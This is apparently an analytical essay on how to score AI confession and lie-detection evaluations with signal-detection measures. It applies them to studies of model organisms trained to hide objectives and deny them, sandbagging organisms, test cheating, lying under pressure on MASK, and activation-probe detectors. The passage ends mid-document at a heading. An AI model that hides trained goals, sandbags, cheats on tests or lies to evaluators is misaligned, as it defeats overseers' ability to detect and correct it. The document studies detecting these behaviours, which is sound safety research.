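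The same five models also completed 133 episodes without cheating. Those episodes could have shown how often an agent falsely confesses to cheating, but the judges read only the episodes with cheating. The two Claude models in the study never cheated, so they have no confession rate, although they reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 episodes. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence that gave the specification priority over the tests, none of the seven models cheated in 280 episodes, so the confession rate was undefined for all of them.

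A test made up only of clean cases has the opposite problem, because a model that always answers no gets full marks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which Claude had to find out why a computing job was failing, and the right decision was always to take no corrective action. Opus 4.7, an older model, scored higher than Mythos 5. Anthropic attributes this to Opus 4.7's general hesitancy to act and says it was not more thorough.

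Every case in another test from the same document contains a flaw, either in a data set or in the code that handles it. Opus 5 identified problems in every case. It also got full marks on the test where the right decision was not to act. Both results are consistent with good judgment, but a model that raised every possible doubt and never acted would score just as well. Adding cases without flaws to the first test and cases that call for action to the second would distinguish the two explanations.

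### The joint miss rate

Some evaluations count the cases in which a model misbehaves and then does not confess, as a share of all cases. This is the joint miss rate:

joint miss rate = g × (1 − H)

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that OpenAI trained to write a separate report on whether its answer had followed its instructions. Averaged over evaluations designed to induce misbehaviour, the chance that the model failed to comply and then did not confess was 4.4%.

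Very different models can have that same figure. A model that misbehaves in 20% of cases and confesses to 78% of them has a joint miss rate of 0.20 × 0.22, or 4.4%. A model that misbehaves in 5% of cases and confesses to only 12% of them has the same rate (0.05 × 0.88). A model that misbehaves in 4% of cases and never confesses scores slightly better, at 4%, and a model that always confesses scores 0%, however often it misbehaves.

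The joint miss rate therefore depends on how often a model misbehaves, as well as on its sensitivity and bias. Two models are easier to compare if they misbehave equally often. In Ozer and Nti's study, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Plus each cheated in 83 of 120 episodes. Kimi cheated without clear disclosure in 11% of all episodes and Qwen in 44%, and this difference comes entirely from how often they disclosed their cheating. The two Claude models score 0% because they never cheated.

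OpenAI's announcement distinguishes all four outcomes, including false positives, in which the model complied but confessed anyway. A chart sorts the results on each data set into these categories, and their shares would be enough to calculate both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. OpenAI also says that confessions are very likely to be accurate and that errors usually come from honest confusion. But the headline figure of 4.4% covers only one of the four outcomes, so it doesn't show whether the model is good at recognising its lapses or just inclined to report them.

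The announcement also describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained a model with a reward it could cheat. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had not complied. This is a hit rate, and a model that confessed every time would reach it too. OpenAI's reward for confessions does consider whether the analysis of compliance is accurate, which should discourage false confessions if the grader notices them.

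The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per instruction or per answer. A confession in OpenAI's format states whether the answer followed each instruction that it should have. Suppose a model wrongly reports a breach for 5% of the instructions it has followed. If each answer has ten instructions and the errors are independent, the confessions for about 40% of fully compliant answers will report at least one false breach.

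### F1

F1 is a standard score for classifiers. It combines recall, which is another name for the hit rate, with precision, the share of yes answers that are right. In terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The F1 formula omits correct rejections. A model that always says yes has an F1 of 2g / (1 + g), where g is the share of cases that are guilty. That is 0.67 when half the cases are guilty and 0.95 when nine in ten are. A model that never says yes scores 0 by convention, even if it has excellent evidence and only its strict threshold keeps it from confessing. An F1 of 0 therefore gives no information about sensitivity.

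Models A, B and C from the first section show how much the base rate matters. A and B distinguish guilty from clean cases equally well, but A has a lenient threshold for confessing and B has a strict one. C confesses in nearly every case, whether guilty or clean.

| Share of guilty cases | Model A | Model B | Model C | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
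| 90% | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

When 2% of cases are guilty, B has the highest F1. When half are guilty, A ranks first, C second and B third. When 90% are guilty, a model that always says yes scores higher than all three. F1 mixes sensitivity with bias, and scores from data sets with different base rates are not comparable. A reader who knows the base rate g can at least check whether a published F1 is higher than the always-yes score.

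### The MASK honesty score

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a widely used honesty benchmark, measures lying rather than confessions of lying. It is designed to separate honesty from accuracy, because a model can repeat a falsehood it believes or deny a truth it knows. Each of its 1,500 examples is about a checkable statement, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020.

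For most examples, the model gets a prompt that pressures it to make a false statement, for instance in a press release. Researchers then establish its belief by asking about the same fact three times without pressure. For true-or-false statements, they also ask two indirect questions. Another language model extracts the definite claim, if any, from each reply. If the claim made under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie. A noncommittal reply counts as evasion, and inconsistent answers to the neutral questions mean the model has no belief on the matter.

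The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of all examples in which the model lies. Evasion and lack of belief both count as not lying, so a model that evaded every question would score 100%, the same as one that always told the truth.

Scores for real models show the effect. The table uses Ren and colleagues' results and adds two other ways of scoring them:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | MASK score | Honest ÷ (honest + lied) | Honest − lied |
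|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% | +0.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% | +21.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 44% | −6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% | −22.7 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 18% | −48.8 |
| Always evades | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | undefined | 0 |

Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, has the highest MASK score of the five real models, mainly because it rarely combined a consistent belief with a definite answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B have nearly the same score, but Claude was honest more than twice as often. Claude is clearly ahead of both Llama models on each of the other two measures.

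In the comments on the online announcement of *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader suggested the first alternative, the honest share of definite answers. The team replied that both measures are equally valid, but that the alternative drops different examples for different models, which might make comparisons unfair. They also said that a fully evasive model should count as lying 0% of the time. They acknowledged that lies of omission count as evasion, although they can mislead a user just as a false statement can.

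The second alternative follows the rule Anthropic uses in its test of factual knowledge, which subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones and counts an abstention as zero. A model that always abstains scores 0, and a model must give more correct answers than incorrect ones to score higher. For MASK, this rule would reward honest answers as well as penalise lies.

The treatment of these other replies also affects a main finding. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). Smaller models more often lack a consistent belief, and without one their replies can't be marked as lies. When the researchers excluded examples where a model had no consistent belief, the correlation with honesty was weaker but still negative. It disappeared when they also ran each prompt ten times and counted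 a model as lying if it lied in any run. The evidence that larger models are no more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are less honest.

Anthropic's document for Opus 5 still uses MASK. It defines the honesty rate as the share of prompts in which the model did not contradict its own belief, so an evasive answer counts as honest. Opus 5 lied slightly more often than two other Claude models and less often than the rest.

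xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 uses a modified version that no longer counts a reply as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. By that measure, Grok 4.5 was dishonest in 0.67% of cases and Grok 4.6 in 1.90%. The 63% for Grok 2 is not comparable, because the change in grading could account for part of the drop. Without the share of evasive replies, the new figures also do not show how often either model told the truth.

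For a time, xAI used a MASK score as a condition for release. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes a 2025 rule under which xAI would deploy a model if its dishonesty rate on MASK was below 50%. A model that evaded every question would have passed, as would all but two of the models in Ren and colleagues' results. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect in June refers more generally to a set of benchmarks for properties relevant to loss of control.

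The MASK score measures how often a model lies under pressure, and it mixes honesty with readiness to give a definite answer. MASK has no signal-detection hit rate or false-alarm rate, because the model does not classify cases as guilty or innocent.

### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

Ren and colleagues also used their labels for a small confession test that included both lies and honest replies. After each of GPT-4o's replies under pressure, they took the model out of its role and asked about the reply, giving it a chance to admit it had lied. They left out evasive replies. GPT-4o's answers matched the labels in 83.6% of cases, which they present as evidence that the benchmark detects real lies.

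The 83.6% is plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right:

accuracy = g × H + (1 − g) × (1 − F)

GPT-4o lied about twice as often as it was honest, so a model that always said "I lied" would have matched about 67% of the labels, and one that never said so would have matched 33%. The observed figure is higher than both, but very different behaviors could produce it. GPT-4o might have confessed readily, to every lie and also to half of its honest answers, or it might have confessed cautiously, to 76% of its lies and none of its honest answers.

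Label errors add to the uncertainty. Hand-assigned labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of 150 examples drawn from all the models. Even a perfectly candid model might therefore score well below 100%, and GPT-4o's score of 83.6% could be closer to the achievable maximum than it appears.

Balanced accuracy gives guilty and clean cases equal weight whatever their numbers:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (H + 1 − F)

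Always saying yes and never saying yes both score 50%, which is a clear improvement. In the GPT-4o example, the two possibilities would score 75% and 88%, although their plain accuracy is the same.

Balanced accuracy depends on the model's threshold for confessing, so it only partly separates sensitivity from bias. A model that confesses in 70% of guilty cases (the hit rate, H) and 30% of clean ones (the false-alarm rate, F) has a balanced accuracy of 70% and a d′ of 1.05. A model that confesses in 99% of guilty cases and 59% of clean ones has the same balanced accuracy, but its d′ is 2.10. Publishing H and F alongside balanced accuracy lets readers tell two such models apart.

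### AUROC and hits at a fixed false-alarm rate

AUROC separates sensitivity from bias. A model that gives every case the same score gets 0.5, whether that score means certain guilt or certain innocence.

The full ROC curve requires graded scores, such as a stated probability of having cheated. Software will also compute an AUROC from yes-or-no answers by drawing straight lines through the one available point, but the result is balanced accuracy. For Model A, it is 0.70, whereas the full curve would give 0.82. A published AUROC is therefore free of response bias only if the scores behind it have enough levels.

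AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. An overseer who can tolerate false alarms in only 1% of clean cases needs to know the hit rate at that point. To find it, researchers set the threshold so that 1% of clean cases exceed it and count the guilty cases that do. If the evidence is normally distributed with equal spread, the result is:

H = Φ(d′ + z(F))

Here Φ is again the share of the standard bell curve below a value. With the evidence that Models A and B share, a false-alarm rate of 10% gives a hit rate of 50%. The hit rate falls to 36% at a 5% false-alarm rate and to 15% at 1%. Despite an AUROC of 0.82, such a detector would therefore miss 85% of guilty cases at the 1% rate.

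Detectors with the same AUROC can also have different hit rates at a given false-alarm rate. If the evidence varied 1.5 times as much in guilty cases as in clean ones and AUROC were still 0.82, the hit rate at 1% false alarms would be 32%. The choice between two detectors may therefore depend on which false-alarm rate matters in practice.

Like AUROC, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate removes the effect of each model's own threshold, since the researcher sets a new one for every model. A detector that gives every case the same score can reach a 1% false-alarm rate only by flagging cases at random, and it would then catch 1% of the guilty ones. The estimate needs many clean cases, because with only 100, a single unusual case determines the 1% threshold.

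### Expected calibration error

Some evaluations ask whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in group) × |average confidence − share correct|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero is a perfect score, but a model can achieve it even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli illustrates this with two imaginary models. The first reports 90% confidence in every answer and gets 90% right. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. The second gets 80% right, with 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.16, but its AUROC is 1 because its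 confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

The same applies if the model states the probability that it misbehaved and the researcher compares this with the share of guilty cases, g, using expected calibration error (ECE). A model that always says 100% has an ECE of 1 − g, and one that always says 0% has an ECE of g. If 90% of cases are guilty, always saying 100% gives a fairly good ECE of 0.1 and always saying 90% gives a perfect 0, even though neither answer distinguishes guilty cases from innocent ones.

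ECE thus measures whether the level of confidence is right, which is closer to bias than to sensitivity. It is still useful, because an overseer who investigates whenever the stated chance of misconduct exceeds 10% needs those probabilities to be accurate. AUROC measures how well the probabilities rank cases but not whether they are accurate, so it helps to report both.

### When a simple rate is enough

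For some purposes, it does not matter whether a low miss rate comes from good discrimination or from a lenient threshold. OpenAI describes confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis. If an unreported sabotage attempt could do great damage and a false confession takes only a few minutes to check, the developer wants few misses. The developer can then use the joint miss rate directly, since 4.4% means 44 unreported failures in every 1,000 tasks like those in the evaluation. MASK's treatment of evasion can be defended on similar grounds, because a user who mainly wants to avoid false statements is better off with a refusal than with a lie.

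The defence depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks with 20 guilty ones, Model A misses 8 fewer than Model B but makes 392 more false confessions. A is better than B only if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is more than 245 times as bad, investigating all 1,000 tasks is better than relying on A's confessions. A low miss rate is useful only if the model also clears enough honest work to save the overseer effort, and a count of misses does not show whether it does.

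A simple rate also gives developers little guidance on what to fix. If a model confesses to 30% of its misconduct, the developer may need to make it more willing to confess or better at recognising misconduct, since either problem could produce the same hit rate.

| Score | Always yes | Never yes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, guilty cases only | 100% | 0% | Mixes sensitivity and bias |
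| Correct-rejection rate, clean cases only | 0% | 100% | Mixes them |
| Joint miss rate (lower is better) | 0% | g | Mixes them, along with the frequency of misbehaviour |
| F1 | 2g / (1 + g) | 0 | Mixes them and depends on the base rate |
| MASK honesty score | Does not apply; always evading scores 100% | Does not apply | Mixes honesty with readiness to answer |
| Accuracy | g | 1 − g | Mixes them and depends on the base rate |
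| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% | Partly separates them |
| AUROC from graded scores | 0.5 | 0.5 | Separates them |
| Hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate | The fixed rate, by random choice | The fixed rate, by random choice | Separates them at that point |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 1 − g | g | Mixes them; can be perfect with no sensitivity |

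## Asking models whose guilt or innocence is known

To count false confessions, researchers need models they know to be innocent. Model organisms make these easy to find, because each one is an ordinary model modified to have a hidden trait, and the original is a close match without it. Researchers can ask both models the same questions. If the organism really has the trait, a yes from it is a hit, and a yes from the original is a false confession.

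Researchers can also accuse the organism of things it does not do. The original model's answers show whether a question draws a yes from a model with nothing to confess. False accusations show how readily the organism itself says yes. The original model's answers cannot show this, because the training that planted the trait may also have changed the organism's threshold for saying yes, as may the extra training not to confess that many organisms receive.

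### False confessions from untouched models

Cooney and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model that researchers have often used to build model organisms. In one set of yes-or-no questions, the unmodified model gave four false answers. It said that it had a hidden objective, a goal it was not meant to disclose to users, a hidden goal related to how it is evaluated, and an objective to do whatever reward models rate highly. (A reward model scores another model's answers during training.)

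They also asked 40 questions about each of four traits: inventing citations, withholding help that might harm animals, flattering Anthropic's researchers, and self-promotion. Nobody had trained Llama-3.3-70B to have any of these traits, but it falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about each. Two unmodified Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. Over all 160 questions, Llama falsely confessed 31 times, while one Qwen model did so once and the other four times.

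An organism built from Llama-3.3-70B could therefore confess on a fifth of these questions without any knowledge of its trait. The same rate from an organism built from either Qwen model would be strong evidence that it had such knowledge.

### An organism that confessed less than the original

Cooney and colleagues also put the questions about hidden objectives to an organism built from Llama-3.3-70B, which other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that aim. They print every answer from the organism and the original model, so the yes answers can be counted. Of the 11 questions whose charges are true of the organism, the organism said yes to three and the innocent original said yes to four.

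The organism and the original model both said that they had a hidden objective and a goal they were not meant to disclose. Without the original's answers for comparison, the organism might seem to have partly confessed. The organism's only other true confession was that it would exploit a new reward-model bias if told about one, but the original denied that it would. Four further charges were false for both models. The organism affirmed one of them, a secret objective to take over the world, and the original affirmed none.

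These numbers are far too small to show that the organism confesses less than the original. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 10% to 57% for the organism and from 15% to 65% for the original. The organism would have had to say yes to 10 of the 11 questions to differ from the original's four at the usual 5% significance level. Even that threshold is too lenient, because several questions are near-paraphrases of each other. The source's text also mentions 22 questions and names five false affirmations by the original, while its table has 21 questions and lists only four.

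The count also doesn't prove that the organism is unaware of its objective. Its training in concealment may have made its threshold for answering yes stricter than the original model's, which could hide real knowledge. But its yes answers are not evidence of that knowledge, because an innocent model gives about as many.

### True and false accusations of sandbagging

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on tests. Cooney and colleagues put 11 questions about it, and about related kinds of misconduct, to five organisms from an earlier sandbagging study and to five untouched models. One organism underperforms only on a set of school maths problems and another only on certain hacking exercises, so each faced some true charges and some false ones. Counting the published answers gives these totals:

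| Model | Admitted true charges | Admitted false charges |
|---|---|---|
| Beren | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Cedar | 2 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Oak | 2 of 3 | 1 of 8 |
| Tarun | 1 of 5 | 3 of 6 |
| Willow | 3 of 3 | 7 of 8 |
| All five organisms | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 32 (47%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untouched | – | 3 of 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untouched | – | 6 of 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, untouched | – | 0 of 11 each |

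The pooled rates for the organisms give a d′ of about 0.13, which is close to no discrimination, but pooling hides large differences in their thresholds for admitting a charge. Willow admitted every true charge, but it also falsely said that its developers had trained it to attack humanity and to copy its weights to start a rogue deployment. Oak admitted only one of eight false charges and may have had some real ability to tell true charges from false ones, but three true charges are too few to be sure.

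A hit rate can be misleading on its own. When asked whether they were trained to underperform strategically on certain evaluations, all five organisms answered yes, a hit rate of 100%, but both untouched Llama models also answered yes.

### When the model has to name its trait

An open question, such as what makes the model different from other assistants, is harder to answer correctly by accident than a yes-or-no question, which names the trait and invites agreement. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) asked open questions of 14 model organisms built from Llama-3.3-70B, each with a different hidden trait and extra training not to confess it.

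They then distilled each organism, which means that they trained a second model, the student, to imitate its answers to ordinary chat requests. They hoped that the student would pick up the trait faster than the habit of concealing it. A judge model that knew the trait counted a confession only if the answer mentioned it. The students confessed much more than the organisms:

| Instructions to the model | Organisms | Students |
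|---|---|---|
| Gives it a name and a developer | 4% | 16% |
| Says it has a secret goal and asks it to be transparent | 7% | 40% |
| Says it has a goal and forbids it to deny this | 22% | 65% |

An instruction that forbids denial could make even an innocent model confess. To test this, Prasanna and colleagues distilled a teacher with no planted trait and scored the student's answers against all 14 traits. With denial forbidden, this innocent student matched 12 of the traits in at most 1.5% of answers. It matched the other two, self-promotion and seeking an emotional bond with the user, in 16.5%. Students whose teachers had those traits reached 97% and 100%. Distillation explains only part of the 16.5%, since Llama-3.3-70B matched the two traits in 6.5% and 9% of answers before distillation.

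On Cooney and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed 20% of the time to three of the traits with matches of 1.5% or less. The two studies used different questions and slightly different innocent models, but the gap suggests that many false confessions occur because models agree with a description that someone else supplies.

The innocent student still confessed to other things. In one answer, it said its goal was to prioritise "self-replication and data accumulation" over accurate or helpful responses, and it described tactics for keeping users engaged. This confession is specific and alarming, although nobody had trained the model to behave this way. A judge looking for one of the 14 traits would correctly count no match, but an overseer who did not know what to look for might start an investigation.

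Prasanna and colleagues tested this with an auditor model that read a set of answers without knowing the trait and could conclude that there was none. After reading 50 answers from unmodified Llama-3.3-70B, the auditor correctly concluded that there was no trait in only 8% of trials when Llama was forbidden to deny having one, compared with 49% when it was instructed to be transparent and 53% when it was given only a name. The auditor's instructions also favoured accusation. They included a warning that models without a trait invent generic goals, but required the auditor to commit to the most likely hidden behaviour "even if the evidence is weak".

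When denial was forbidden, the same auditor identified at least the topic of the guilty students' traits from three answers in 78% of trials. Under that instruction, then, an auditor can learn little from the answers about whether a model has a hidden trait, but a good deal about which trait it has, if it has one.

### Adapters that make a model describe itself

Another approach is to train models to report what they have learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hundreds of copies of one model different known behaviours, then trained a single adapter (a small set of extra weights) to make each copy describe its own behaviour. The adapter is meant to work on new models whose behaviour nobody knows.

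They tested it on 56 organisms, giving an investigator model ten guesses about each. The investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. All 56 organisms had a hidden behaviour, so 59% is a hit rate. The reward-model organism described earlier admitted 16 of its 52 trained habits with the adapter and two without it. This comparison does not show how many of the 52 an innocent model would claim with the adapter attached.

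Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter has a high false-positive rate. It tends to report the behaviours used in training even on models that lack them, and the problem is worst on the original model. They measured false reports directly for sandbagging. With the adapter attached, two organisms that sandbag reported sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, and organisms with other traits did so in 15.8%. This gives a d′ of about 0.56 for a single response, so one report of sandbagging is weak evidence that a model sandbags.

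The mix of training models also affects how often the adapter reports a problem. When Shenoy and colleagues included models with harmless behaviours in training, the rate of correct reports on one group of organisms fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suggest that training on so many harmless models makes the adapter less likely to report harm, which would mean it applies a stricter threshold. Confirming this would require showing that false reports also fell.

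Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, compared Shenoy and colleagues' adapter with their own, which they train separately for each model on data from that model's training. They tested seven models with a hidden behaviour and one without. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter worked almost perfectly on some models and failed completely on others. On two of the models where it failed, at least 99% of responses described a behaviour the model did not have. Across all eight models, such invented behaviours made up 59% of responses with Shenoy and colleagues' adapter and 29% with the new one. Independent raters found a smaller improvement, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

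Most of these invented reports came from guilty models that confessed to the wrong thing. Yes-or-no scoring would have counted them as hits.

Two features of the newer method favour admissions. It trains the model to continue answers such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is", which teaches it to find something to report. The main score counts a success if any of five answers to a question matches the true behaviour, which raises false matches as well as true ones. If a model claimed some behaviour in 10% of answers, and the answers were independent, the claim would appear at least once in 41% of sets of five.

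Ordinary training had at most made the model without a hidden behaviour more thorough in its answers, so Kutsyk and Zieliński counted its claims of unusual thoroughness as correct. Even with no adapter, it made such a claim at least once for 55% of the questions. Assistants readily say that they are thorough, so a model can score high on this target with little self-knowledge.

### Confessions from censored models

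Some models already give false answers, so researchers don't need to build a model organism. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* uses Chinese models that often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects but sometimes answer the same questions truthfully, so the same model supplies both guilty and clean cases. The researchers labelled each answer by comparing it with a list of established facts. They dropped answers with mixed results, which probably made the remaining cases easier to tell apart.

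They then asked each model whether its last answer contained anything inaccurate or biased. Qwen3-32B confessed more often after false answers than after true ones, but it also made a fair number of false confessions. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after true answers than after false ones, so its d′ was negative. This may be because censorship training taught it to treat departures from the official account as errors.

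The researchers also showed the censored models the same answers but attributed them to another model. Their accuracy was then close to an uncensored model's. The censored models could evaluate the statements, but they did so less accurately when asked about their own conduct.

### The opposite bias

In *Strangers to Themselves*, the usual bias is towards denial. The 12 models underestimated how often they would behave harmfully by 19 percentage points on average, and by 42 points on PropensityBench, a test of misuse by AI agents.

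To isolate the effect of asking a model about itself, the researchers asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The models showed a response bias in their own favor. On six tests where a high rate is harmful, they gave figures 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and they rated themselves higher on a test of ability, where a high rate is good.

The researchers in this study also asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would abandon a correct answer if a user pushed back. It answered 0% for every academic subject, although its measured rate varied. The model that had falsely admitted to secret objectives therefore denied an ordinary fault that it did have. A false-alarm rate measured with one set of questions may not apply to another, even for the same model.

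A model asked which of two situations would make it misbehave more often does not have to admit to any particular rate. The average correlation with behaviour was +0.22 for these comparisons, against +0.04 for direct reports. Much of the improvement may come from general knowledge about AI systems, because direct questions about AI agents in general reached +0.16. The improvement therefore does not show that the models were concealing knowledge of themselves.

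The researchers also tried a list experiment, a survey method in which the respondent says only how many statements on a list are true, so no single admission is visible. It did not help where direct reports had failed. They conclude that their tests cannot fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

### Whether an organism knows its own trait

When a model organism denies a trait it has, the denial is a miss, but it is a lie only if the organism believes it has the trait. Training can make a model respond in a certain way without making it believe that it does. Cooney and colleagues quote the team that built the sandbagging organisms, who wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If that is right, even an honest organism would have no basis for telling true charges from false ones.

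Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence that their own organisms held the planted beliefs in situations unlike those in training. They asked the models that were supposed to believe the user was female or male to translate sentences into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. Across a set of such tasks, the organisms based on Qwen3.5 acted on the planted belief 60% of the time, and those based on Qwen3.6 78% of the time. An earlier organism with a planted belief that the user was female still assumed a male user in 23% of cases.

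They also discarded any response in which the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, which gave an advantage to the one detector in their study that read the reasoning. They acknowledge that this approach is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only use organisms whose lies they can already detect in some setting, which excludes models that hide their beliefs more thoroughly.

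Prasanna and colleagues had the same difficulty with a second group of organisms, whose makers used a different method to train them not to confess. With denial forbidden, these organisms confessed in 0.3% of answers and their students in 7%, compared with 22% and 65% for the first group. The second group might conceal the trait more strongly (a stricter threshold, in signal detection terms) or might have lost access to it (a lower sensitivity).

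To choose between these explanations, Prasanna and colleagues used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The tool identified the trait in 32% to 41% of attempts for the first group and in 5% to 6% for the second, which suggests that the second group had less access to it. But some of the second group's students confessed more often early in training than later, as if they had first learned about the trait and then learned to hide it. Prasanna and colleagues favour loss of access but do not rule out concealment.

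## Lie detectors: ranking statements and setting a threshold

A lie detector scores each statement without needing the model to confess, and the user sets the threshold above which a score counts as a lie. The detector may fail because it doesn't reliably score lies above honest statements, or because the threshold is in the wrong place. AUROC depends only on the ranking, while balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold, so comparing the two helps show which problem a detector has.

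### Four detectors

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors that rely on different evidence. In one, a judge model (GPT-5.5 Pro) reads the conversation, including the reasoning the tested model wrote before answering. The researchers removed the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) because it might contain an order to lie. The judge rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and the researchers count a rating of 8 or more as a lie. They chose this cutoff by rule of thumb.

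The activation probe reads a model's internal activations while the model makes a statement. It is trained on factual statements that come after an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The probe scores each token (a word or part of a word) in a reply and averages the scores.

The "did you lie?" probe also reads activations, but only at the "yes" or "no" the model gives when asked whether it lied in its last message. Its training data include honest answers, lies the model then confesses, and lies it then denies. A "no" can follow either a lie or an honest answer, so the probe needs evidence beyond the word itself.

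The fourth detector is a classifier that uses 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. After the model makes a statement, the researchers ask it these questions and record how much more probable "yes" was than "no" for each. The classifier learns which patterns of answers tend to follow lies.

For the two probes and the classifier, Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of replies to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. This requires no labelled lies, but it fixes the false-alarm rate only for ordinary replies. Honest answers to questions about secret goals may score quite differently. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on detecting attempts to get round a model's safeguards, uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-alarm rate on new data.

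### From prompted lies to trained lies

In the first test, 31 open models answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. Half of the lying prompts also included an instruction to keep up the lie if challenged. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.98 on several models that reason in writing, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on four older models that do not.

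The second test used 13 model organisms of seven types, all built from two Qwen models and trained to deny their hidden behaviour. The table compares median results on these trained lies with results on prompted lies from the same base models:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
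| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the test favoured it because Cooney and colleagues had kept only responses whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. For example, one organism's reasoning included the line "I should deny knowing the user's gender in my text output". A judge would have much less evidence if a model's written reasoning left out such statements.

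### How much of the loss comes from the threshold

The published medians allow a rough split between lost discrimination and a badly placed threshold. If scores for lies and honest answers are normally distributed with equal spread, d′ is √2 × z(AUROC), and the best balanced accuracy at any threshold is Φ(d′/2). An AUROC of 0.75 gives a d′ of 0.95 and a best balanced accuracy of 0.68. The two middle columns below come from this calculation, not from the study:

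| Detector, on trained lies | AUROC | Best possible balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy at exactly 1% false alarms | Observed balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The activation probe's balanced accuracy fell by 0.33. About half of that fall, from 0.85 to 0.68, reflects poorer discrimination, and the rest reflects the threshold. The "did you lie?" probe's balanced accuracy fell by 0.16, of which about 0.13 reflects poorer discrimination. These splits are approximate because the median AUROC and the median balanced accuracy may come from different models. The equal-spread assumption is also doubtful. On prompted lies, the activation probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85, slightly above the formula's maximum of 0.83.

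A strict threshold can lower balanced accuracy even if it hasn't shifted. At exactly 1% false alarms, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch only about 8.5% of lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The activation probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 is close to that, so its threshold may have been very strict but worked as intended.

The "did you lie?" probe's 0.65 is harder to reach at 1% false alarms. With equal spreads and a strict threshold, reaching 0.65 would take a false-alarm rate of about 13% and a hit rate of about 43%. In that case the threshold did shift, which improved the result. The other possibility is that the probe's scores varied nearly twice as much for lies as for honest answers. The false-alarm rate on the organisms' own honest answers would help distinguish these explanations.

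To find out whether training caused the losses, Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to tell an ordinary Qwen model to behave like the organisms that secretly assume the user's gender. The activation probe and the classifier still had balanced accuracies of about 0.50 and AUROCs no higher than 0.70, so these two detectors did poorly on this kind of lie even without training. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90, so its losses on the trained gender organisms probably came from the training.

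### A mistake in setting a threshold

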